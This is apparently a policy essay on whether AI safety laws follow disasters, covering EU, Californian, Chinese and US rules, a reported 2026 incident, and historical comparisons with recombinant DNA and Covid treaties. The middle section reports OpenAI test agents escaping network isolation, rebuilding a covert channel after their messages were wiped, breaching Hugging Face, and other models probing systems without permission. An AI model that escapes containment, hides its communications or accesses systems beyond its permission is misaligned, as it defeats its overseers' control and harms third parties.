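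The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It was the first treaty on AI intended to be legally binding, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. It comes closer than any of the statutes to addressing the danger of someone using AI to take power, because countries that join must try to prevent AI from being used to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. But it sets no penalties, lets each government decide how to apply its principles to private companies, excludes national defence, and does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect national security. It needs five ratifications to take effect and did not have them by the end of 2025.

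China had the fastest national response to ChatGPT. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. They require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and they forbid content that would undermine the state's authority. The rules are binding and came before any disaster, but they strengthen the government's control over AI instead of limiting it.

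### What took the place of a disaster

ChatGPT had much the same effect as a focusing event, although it did not meet Birkland's definition because it caused no large-scale harm. Ministers could try it themselves, and it made general-purpose AI an urgent subject within weeks. It also gave legislators who wanted stricter rules an obvious example.

The comparison with social media made politicians eager to act early, but it didn't supply a specific law to pass, so it worked only where a proposal was ready. The EU had a bill halfway through its legislature, and China had just finished rules for algorithms and synthetic media that it could extend. The United States Congress had no comparable bill or rules. In May 2023, at a hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.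 Many senators agreed with him, yet Congress passed no law on the safety of frontier models in the next two years.

Expert warnings influenced which dangers the laws mention. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Without such warnings, European law probably would not mention "loss of control", and Californian law probably would not define catastrophic risk. The warnings did not stop California's governor from vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024.

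Smaller harms still influenced AI laws that passed without a disaster. Much of the original EU proposal responded to existing problems, such as biased hiring software and facial recognition in public places. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. The Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties, also banned systems that generate such images, with effect from 2 December 2026. Legislators acted quickly on a harm with identifiable victims while delaying rules whose beneficiaries nobody could name.

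The laws also passed because they required little that was new. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most burdensome of the first steps it lists, such as risk assessments. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Like the Antarctic Treaty, these laws were easy to accept because they required the parties to give up little. Making a company's promise a legal duty could still be valuable if competition later gives the company a reason to break it.

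### Whether rules should wait for evidence

Many opponents of SB 1047 accepted that AI might need rules but thought these ones lacked evidence. Casper and colleagues quote Newsom, who called in his veto message for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", and a letter from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California, who saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They also quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence mean little because there are no past data to calibrate them. A group of seventeen researchers likewise proposed that governments require strong evidence of a risk before making heavy policy commitments.

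There is a good case for waiting for evidence of harm before legislating, because a legislature that guesses wrong about a danger can burden companies needlessly, miss the real problem, and protect the largest developers from rivals that can't afford lawyers.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence depends on the rules, because developers hold most of the relevant information and have reasons not to share it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some users. The company fixed the problem but never published an account of what went wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write dangers down, since the documents might come up in court. Governments that wait for evidence before regulating may therefore wait a long time.

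Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and they accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone these. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks, report incidents and allow outside checks. Casper and colleagues argue that poor understanding is a reason to adopt process rules, because the rules produce the missing information and impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small. They list fifteen such measures. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five, South Korea had fully adopted three, and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

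Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for proof to delay action. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both statements beside a passage from the Lofgren letter and invite readers to guess which is which. They add that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to AI companies that their article did not disclose.

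The comparison is weaker than the rest of their case. It shows that a threatened industry will ask for more proof whether or not the danger is real, so a legislator can learn very little from the request itself. Tobacco and fossil fuels are on the list because they turned out to be harmful. To know how often demands for proof are a mistake, one would also have to count the false alarms, as Birkland counted the disasters that led to no law. The evidence against smoking was also already strong by 1965, since the US Surgeon General had published a report on it the year before, while nobody had comparable evidence of AI catastrophes in 2024.

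The argument for process rules doesn't depend on the comparison, and it seems to be largely accepted. Rishi Bommasani, who is listed first on the article by seventeen researchers, was also a lead writer of the California report, which recommends policies that generate evidence and proposes several of the same measures as Casper and colleagues. SB 53 consists almost entirely of process rules. But a process rule reduces a danger only if somebody reads the reports and has the authority to respond, and under SB 53 no official can stop a release because a report is alarming. The reports also couldn't show whether a model's owner plans to use it to seize power, although tests might show that the model obeys unlawful orders.

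### Whether anyone would have to stop

None of these laws prohibits a company from training a more capable model. The EU has the strongest power over models that already exist. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although these are formally requests, a developer that refuses risks a fine. However, it could leave the European market and keep running the model elsewhere.

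The EU AI Act may not cover models that a company has not yet released. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that in October the AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain models during tests, while lawyers said that the research exemption covered this testing. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four readings of the Act's scope that would include models a company uses internally, but presents the research exemptions as a counterargument. The courts have not settled the matter.

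This gap is particularly serious for takeover risk, because a small group with sole use of the best systems would have no need to sell them. California at least requires reports on internal use, but it can't order a model withdrawn. The EU can order a withdrawal but may have no authority over internal use.

Governments have mostly exempted themselves from these laws. The EU Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea's act has a similar exception. California's law defines a catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, so a bloodless coup would not qualify. The EU does limit what a government can do to its own people by banning social scoring and most live facial recognition by police, though the facial recognition ban has exceptions for serious crimes and terrorist threats. Whistleblower protections may be the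 most useful part of these laws against someone trying to seize power, as long as companies and governments still employ people willing to expose wrongdoing, as the FBI's Mark Felt did during Watergate.

National laws do not cover most of the world, and most experts in one survey did not expect a treaty to fill the gap soon. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics, campaigners and industry representatives in two rounds in mid-2024. Of the 22 who took part in the first round, 28% thought multilateral treaties or governance bodies were likely to provide robust global AI governance by 2030, 37% thought it unlikely and 36% were neutral, but 86% considered it desirable. Only 9% expected governments to severely restrict larger and more capable models for safety reasons within a few years, though nearly half wanted them to.

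The researchers invited 203 people, but so few responded that 9% is two people. The panel was unusually friendly to regulation, which makes its pessimism more telling. Its members answered about two years before the incidents of 2026.

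## The AI near-misses of 2026 and the response to them

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Over the next two months OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed more cases in which their models had entered or probed systems without permission. The incidents did no known physical harm, which makes the months since July the best test so far of whether AI near-misses can lead to binding rules. By 6 December companies had made promises, President Trump had set up a task force, and California had passed two modest statutes. Congress had passed none of the several strong bills before it.

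### The Hugging Face breach and later disclosures

OpenAI was testing a research model, which it used only internally, on hacking exercises. Many copies of the model worked as separate agents, and OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another. The agents got past both barriers and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets that developers share. They reached its internal data and credentials.

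OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each published an account of the breach on 26 August. Muncaster (2026) summarises both in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. METR found that 1,206 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that over 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The agents had first found a way to communicate in May. On 5 July OpenAI's security staff, while responding to an incident, wiped the agents' messages without knowing they existed. By 8 July the agents had set up a new channel.

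OpenAI blamed its models' tendencies to cheat for better scores, persist with tasks that seem impossible, communicate without permission, and adopt one another's goals. It called the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes more disclosures made that month and the political response. Anthropic reported a fourth case in which a Claude model had reached real outside systems during a security test. Google and OpenAI also reported cases, and OpenAI's involved government websites in the United States and Australia. The *New York Times* reported on 29 September that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders that the company supervised its tests poorly, but that the leaders put the release schedule first.

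In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a viral post that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on the industry to slow down.

European law may not have required anyone to report the Hugging Face breach. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* examines the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" seems to mean physical objects, which the agents did not damage. The European Commission has recognised that the definition is poorly suited to frontier models. Legislators who write rules before an accident have to predict what it will look like, and the EU seems to have predicted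 incorrectly in this case.

### Company pauses and the White House accord

The table lists the main American responses and their legal force.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding |
| About 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to give outside evaluators access | Voluntary |
| September | Republican senators block attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills | None |
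| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Voluntary |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord with Trump | Voluntary |
| By 16 October | A federal task force starts work and tells developers to report incidents | Executive |
| 19 November | Three House members publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act | Pending |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | Voluntary |
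| 3 December | The task force and the six companies agree on deadlines | Voluntary |
| 3 December | Senator Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act | Pending |

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates three steps proposed in Amodei's September essay. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together. The United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that he would match it. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no similar commitment.

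OpenAI then went further than Anthropic. After pausing training on 25 September, it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Two months later, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

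Delays like these cost a company money, so they are more than talk. But nobody outside the company can enforce them, and rivals who slow down together may be breaking the law. In September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, and asked to represent other customers too. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. However the courts rule, the risk of such suits is a practical argument for a statute, because competitors would be much safer obeying a common legal limit than agreeing on one themselves.

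On 29 September, weeks after dismissing warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now runs Musk's AI business. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: controls inside each company, a team to monitor them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It does leave room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

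*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Still, the administration, which had called the danger a hoax, was asking for outside audits by the end of the month.

### The task force and its deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force is a federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It had started work by mid-October, with 120 days to complete its first task. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

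The task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. Each company must set up its internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. It must write standards for its internal controls and appoint the independent committee by the end of January. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

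Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. The Chinese technology site IT之家 says nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor. Auditors who start work in January may therefore not know what to check.

The federal government also reviews some models before release, but it is unclear how much choice companies have. In an August letter, five Democratic senators described Executive Order 14409 as a voluntary framework for such reviews (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They complained that the administration's standards were opaque and its responses to recent Anthropic and OpenAI models haphazard. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a licensing law would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the nominally voluntary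 review has become something like an approval requirement.

An informal approval system may well stop a dangerous release. It also gives a president influence over which companies succeed, under standards that outsiders can't read and no statute limits. Anyone worried about people using AI to seize power would gain a check on the companies but would have to accept more discretion for the White House.

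### What California enacted

California's two laws are the clearest binding response. Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September. SB 813 sets up a state system for certifying independent evaluators of AI, and AB 1405 sets one up for registering AI auditors. Legislators introduced both bills in February 2025, well over a year before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have prompted them, though it may have made them easier to sign.

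According to Lau and colleagues, the California laws regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire them. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, does not require audits either. The White House accord asks six companies to hire auditors but has no legal means of making them do it. A statute that required audits by certified auditors would close the gap, and California already has part of it in its rules for auditors.

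Courts could also impose limits without waiting for a legislature. Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models unless it has independent safety guardrails. If Florida succeeded, the ruling would bind OpenAI more tightly than any AI statute in the country, but it would not apply to other developers.

### Congress before and after the breach

Several members of Congress had bills ready when the news broke. Infosecurity Magazine, for which Muncaster writes, had reported the breach by 22 July. The next day, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties. The act's core had appeared seven weeks earlier in a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Also on 23 July, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bipartisan bill that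 would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)).

The July version of FRONTIER would have created an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license independent organisations to verify developers' safety work. The bill would give the under secretary 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It also defines the incidents developers would have to report, including "loss of control". That would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, which the European definition may have missed. A lawyer might still have disputed this, because the definition excludes some behaviour inside a planned evaluation, and the agents were in one when they started.

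In August, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a bill to monitor how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides) gives the July breach as a reason for the bill. On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for mandatory standards set by the government. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts demanded a strong response.

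For a few days in September, an AI safety law looked possible. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. By 14 September, a draft was circulating that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for Congress to act before the midterm elections "essentially shut".

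*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September. House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

Kingdon's three streams explain some of this. The problem was on the front pages and the policy was in draft, but the elections were seven weeks away and the president opposed new regulation. The accord of 29 September may also have taken some pressure off Congress by giving members who wanted to wait an argument for delay.

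### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

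Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the draft much weaker than FRONTIER. He argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now, and that passing it could use up the political opportunity for a stronger law. Anthropic replied that the bill contained proposals it had been making openly since June, which is compatible with Hashim's criticism. A threshold of 50 casualties is a reasonable protection against an official who blocks models arbitrarily, but the Hugging Face breach would have fallen far below it. An agency bound by that threshold could have acted only if it had predicted a much worse accident.

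By the end of November, Amodei was proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and measures to pace the most capable models. But he still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

The bills that followed the election are stronger than the ones before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare the three most serious. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models.

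| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release of a model | Government may block it | Needs approval first | Government may block it |
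| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Regulator may set them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, while SAFE AI would require models to meet standards set by the government. SAFE AI would also require tests before a company uses a model internally, a stage the EU AI Act may not cover. The regulator could cap the growth in a developer's capabilities or computing resources and require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

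SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face was such a third party, and this provision is probably the clearest sign of the summer's incidents in any of the bills. Jacobs linked the bill to the incidents when the sponsors published their outline, saying that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". According to the announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would also include civil penalties, so it would count as binding governance.

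The change on state law may be just as important. The Senate's September draft would have overridden state AI laws, and Anthropic's draft would have overridden some of them. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California would remain free to go further. Hashim and colleagues call this change a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

The bills have become stronger but have lost Republican support. FRONTIER began with sponsors from both parties, but Obernolte has not sponsored the revised version. Trahan says they are still talking. SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor and is still a discussion draft that has not been introduced. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, so the sponsors of FRONTIER and MONITOR will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but to pass a bill they will need some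 Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

SAFE AI would also start slowly. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it on the first day of the new session, most of its rules would apply from July 2028.

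It is too early to say that Congress has failed to respond. By 6 December, 137 days had passed since the first reports of the breach. A law followed the thalidomide story after 87 days and the elixir deaths after about eight months, and in both cases Congress had already been working on a bill for years.

These bills address AI that gets out of control much more than a ruler or an executive who misuses AI. The agents in the Hugging Face breach ignored their instructions, so legislators have proposed kill switches, human oversight and government power to stop a model. But someone trying to seize power would want AI that follows instructions perfectly. The new regulator would also sit in a department whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. Embedded evaluators might notice a model with a hidden loyalty, which could be valuable, but they would report it to the same administration.

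### A hotline with China

In September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in his November essay. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and the first treaty after Chernobyl dealt with warning other countries of nuclear accidents. Such agreements seem to be the easiest for governments to make after a scare, since they give up little and each wants to hear about the other's accidents.

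A government with access to a hotline can still choose not to use it. If one of its country's developers lost control of a model, it might prefer to keep quiet, as the Soviet government did at first after Chernobyl. Other countries can measure radiation that crosses their borders, but an AI model can misbehave inside a company for months without a foreign government noticing. OpenAI's agents were communicating from May to July before the company's own staff understood what was happening.

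The United States and China had already reached one understanding on military AI in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither army wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and the leaders did not agree on a way to check compliance. The agreement at least shows that the two governments could talk about AI before an accident forced them to.

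### Incidents, insiders, jobs and votes

At least three other things were pushing politicians in the same direction as the incidents, so the incidents may not explain everything that happened after July.

The effect of insiders' warnings is the hardest to separate from that of the incidents. Gold's report of momentum in the Senate came seven weeks after news of the breach, but only a day or so after Coxon's resignation. When Schiff (2026) asked on 13 September whether Congress was asleep at the wheel, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, he cited both the "rogue" agents and the warnings from experts and executives. The timing suggests that the warnings turned a technical story into a political one. They would surely have persuaded fewer people, though, if OpenAI had not just published an account of 700 agents attacking another company. Coxon and Amodei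 could cite an actual incident, which earlier critics of the companies had mostly been unable to do.

Fear for jobs probably explains the public's hostility to AI better than it explains the bills. In August 2025, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. That fear had some effect on legislation. California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Newsom signed in September, bars employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire workers. But he vetoed other bills that unions supported, and the three main federal bills focus on testing and blocking dangerous models, not on protecting jobs.

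In spring 2025, a year before the breach, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Congress had still not passed any by the time of the breach, so a lack of public support cannot have been holding it back. In December 2026 the newsletter Transformer published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. The two polls asked questions that are too different to measure how far the incidents changed public opinion.

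Elections both hindered and encouraged AI legislation. The approaching midterms helped to end the Senate's chance to act in September, but the stronger bills came out within a month of the vote. The Democrats' victory in both chambers can't be read as a verdict on AI, because voters were also judging a war with Iran and much else. Still, politicians seem to expect the issue to matter in 2028. Moran, the Republican behind the kill-switch bill, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards, while Trahan has told Democrats that they can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward spending on preparedness, but AI safety may be an exception if Moran and Trahan are right.

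The incidents probably mattered mainly because they made an existing case for regulation believable and influenced what the bills cover. They did not produce the first drafts or the public's support, and they could not deliver the votes needed to pass the bills.

### The case against alarm

Trump has been the most powerful sceptic. On 19 September he blamed Democrats for rising concern about AI risk and data centres, and promised that his administration would not hinder the industry in any way. He offered little argument, and he signed the accord ten days later.

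Others have better reasons to doubt the campaigners' reading of the summer's events. Cris Thomas, a security specialist at the software company Semgrep, objected to the story of an AI that went rogue. People at OpenAI designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept going after the warning signs appeared, so Thomas thinks they are the ones who need to take responsibility. In a broader argument, the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to adapt to AI as it has to other technologies. They favour measures that make society more resilient over drastic measures based on speculation about superintelligence.

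On this view, the Hugging Face breach was a serious but fairly familiar kind of security failure. OpenAI set a model to work on hacking, failed to contain it, and missed the signs for two months. Those mistakes explain the breach without a theory of superintelligence. Companies with a commercial interest in making their products sound powerful may also be too quick to describe an embarrassing mistake as a warning to the world.

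Much of the sceptics' account is persuasive, and the breach is weak evidence that AI is about to escape human control for good. But the account is less convincing as an argument against binding rules. If the fault lay with managers who ignored their staff and kept a test running, safety law has dealt with that sort of fault for a century by requiring inspections and punishing those who skip them. The account also gives no reason to expect OpenAI's rivals to be more careful, and Anthropic and Google disclosed their own incidents within weeks.

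## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In 2026 Congress passed no AI safety law, despite a near-miss, several bills and public support for rules. That fits badly with the simple view that disasters produce stronger rules than foresight does. Two other cases help to test this view: in the 1970s biologists warned of a danger before it had hurt anyone, and in 2020 a pandemic hurt nearly everyone.

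### Recombinant DNA

In June 1973, biologists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that they could now splice together DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford had already shelved a plan to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 a committee he led asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work behind safety barriers that were stricter for experiments with greater estimated danger.

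The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. They bound only NIH-funded research (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*), though other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to a law partly because they would be easier to revise. The United States made the same argument about autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2026. However, NIH took two and a half years to revise its guidelines for the first time.

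In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalls that their ardor "cooled progressively". Two bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. No accident had happened, though a year or two without one was weak evidence that the research was safe. Scientists' lowered estimates of the danger probably mattered more. In June 1977, 137 scientists signed a letter opposing Senator Edward Kennedy's bill (Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*). Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) cites hostility between two House chairmen as another reason the bills failed. Foresight did produce one binding rule in 1977, a city ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that was only slightly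 stricter than the guidelines (Time's *Doomsday*).

Scientists mostly kept to the NIH guidelines, which NIH could enforce by withholding money, while the Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody could inspect for compliance. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes a breach of the guidelines in 1977, when a San Francisco laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. NIH relaxed the rules from 1979 as experiments went on without harm. In 1982, while the Soviet Union was breaking the convention, NIH's advisory committee declined to forbid using the technique for germ warfare, on the grounds that the convention already did.

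### Covid-19

Covid-19 had killed millions of people by December 2021, when members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. *Implementation of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Jon, 2025) describes its central bargain, in which countries would quickly share genetic data on dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make available to WHO 20% of the vaccines and other products they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

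The pandemic agreement is weak for a disaster of this size. Negotiators removed the word "compliance" from the text, and governments need only report periodically on what they have done (Deol, Hannon and colleagues, 2025, *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*). The United States, which was leaving WHO, did not take part, and eleven countries, including Russia and Italy, abstained. But WHO members also amended their older health regulations, which are binding.

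The agreement is not in force either, and as of early December no country has ratified it. Countries cannot sign it until WHO's assembly adopts an annex setting out the details of pathogen sharing, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect. The annex was due in May 2026, but WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that negotiators needed more time. When their latest round ended in November, they promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

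Governments disagree mainly about what countries should get in return for supplying pathogens. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African governments want samples and data to stay in the country or region they came from, and want manufacturers to sign a contract to share products before getting access. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September the negotiators had not yet settled which pathogens the annex would cover.

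The pandemic helped cause this dispute. By November 2023, fewer than a third of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose of a Covid vaccine, compared with nearly four-fifths in high-income countries. Governments that waited longest for vaccines have good reason not to share first and rely on others' generosity later.

### The cases side by side

The table groups the main cases by the shock that came before them. "Disaster" includes serious abuses of power, and "held" means the parties have mostly kept to the rule. A dash means the question does not apply.

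| Rule | Prior shock | Draft ready before the shock | Legal force | Verification | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations, 1919 | Disaster | Drafted during the war | Binding, but nearly every member had a veto | None | No |
| US drug law, 1938 | Disaster | Yes | Binding | Regulator reviews companies' evidence | Yes |
| UN Charter, 1945 | Disaster | Drafted during the war | Binding, but five members can veto enforcement | None | Yes, except against those five |
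| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Disaster | Ideas only | Never adopted | International ownership and inspection | – |
| German Basic Law, Article 79(3), 1949 | Disaster | No | Constitutional | Constitutional court | Yes |
| War Powers Resolution, 1973 | Disaster | Yes | Binding, with no working penalty | President's own reports | Poorly |
| US surveillance law (FISA), 1978 | Disaster | No | Binding, with prison terms | Special court | Broken in 2001, later loosened |
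| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | Disaster | Yes, as guidelines | Binding, without penalties | Neighbours' instruments | Mostly |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Disaster (slow) | Partly | Binding | Members' own reports | Mostly, but five members have left |
| Reactor safety after Fukushima, 2015 | Disaster | No | Not binding | Peer review | – |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Disaster | No | Binding text, not in force | Periodic reports | – |
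| US drug amendments, 1962 | Near-miss | Yes | Binding | Regulator reviews companies' evidence | Yes |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Near-miss | Yes | Binding | Detection from abroad | Mostly |
| Nuclear export guidelines, 1978 | Near-miss | Partly | Not binding | None | Partly |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Near-miss | Partly | Binding, with trade penalties | National data and air measurements | Yes, with one serious breach |
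| IAEA Additional Protocol, 1997 | Near-miss | No | Binding on those that accept it | Wider inspections | Mostly |
| Germ weapons inspection protocol, 2001 | Near-miss (anthrax letters) | Yes | Never adopted | Declarations and visits | – |
| US federal AI safety law, 2026 | Near-miss | Yes | None yet | – | – |
| Arms freeze proposed at The Hague, 1899 | None | – | Never adopted | – | – |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | None | – | Binding | Open inspection | Yes |
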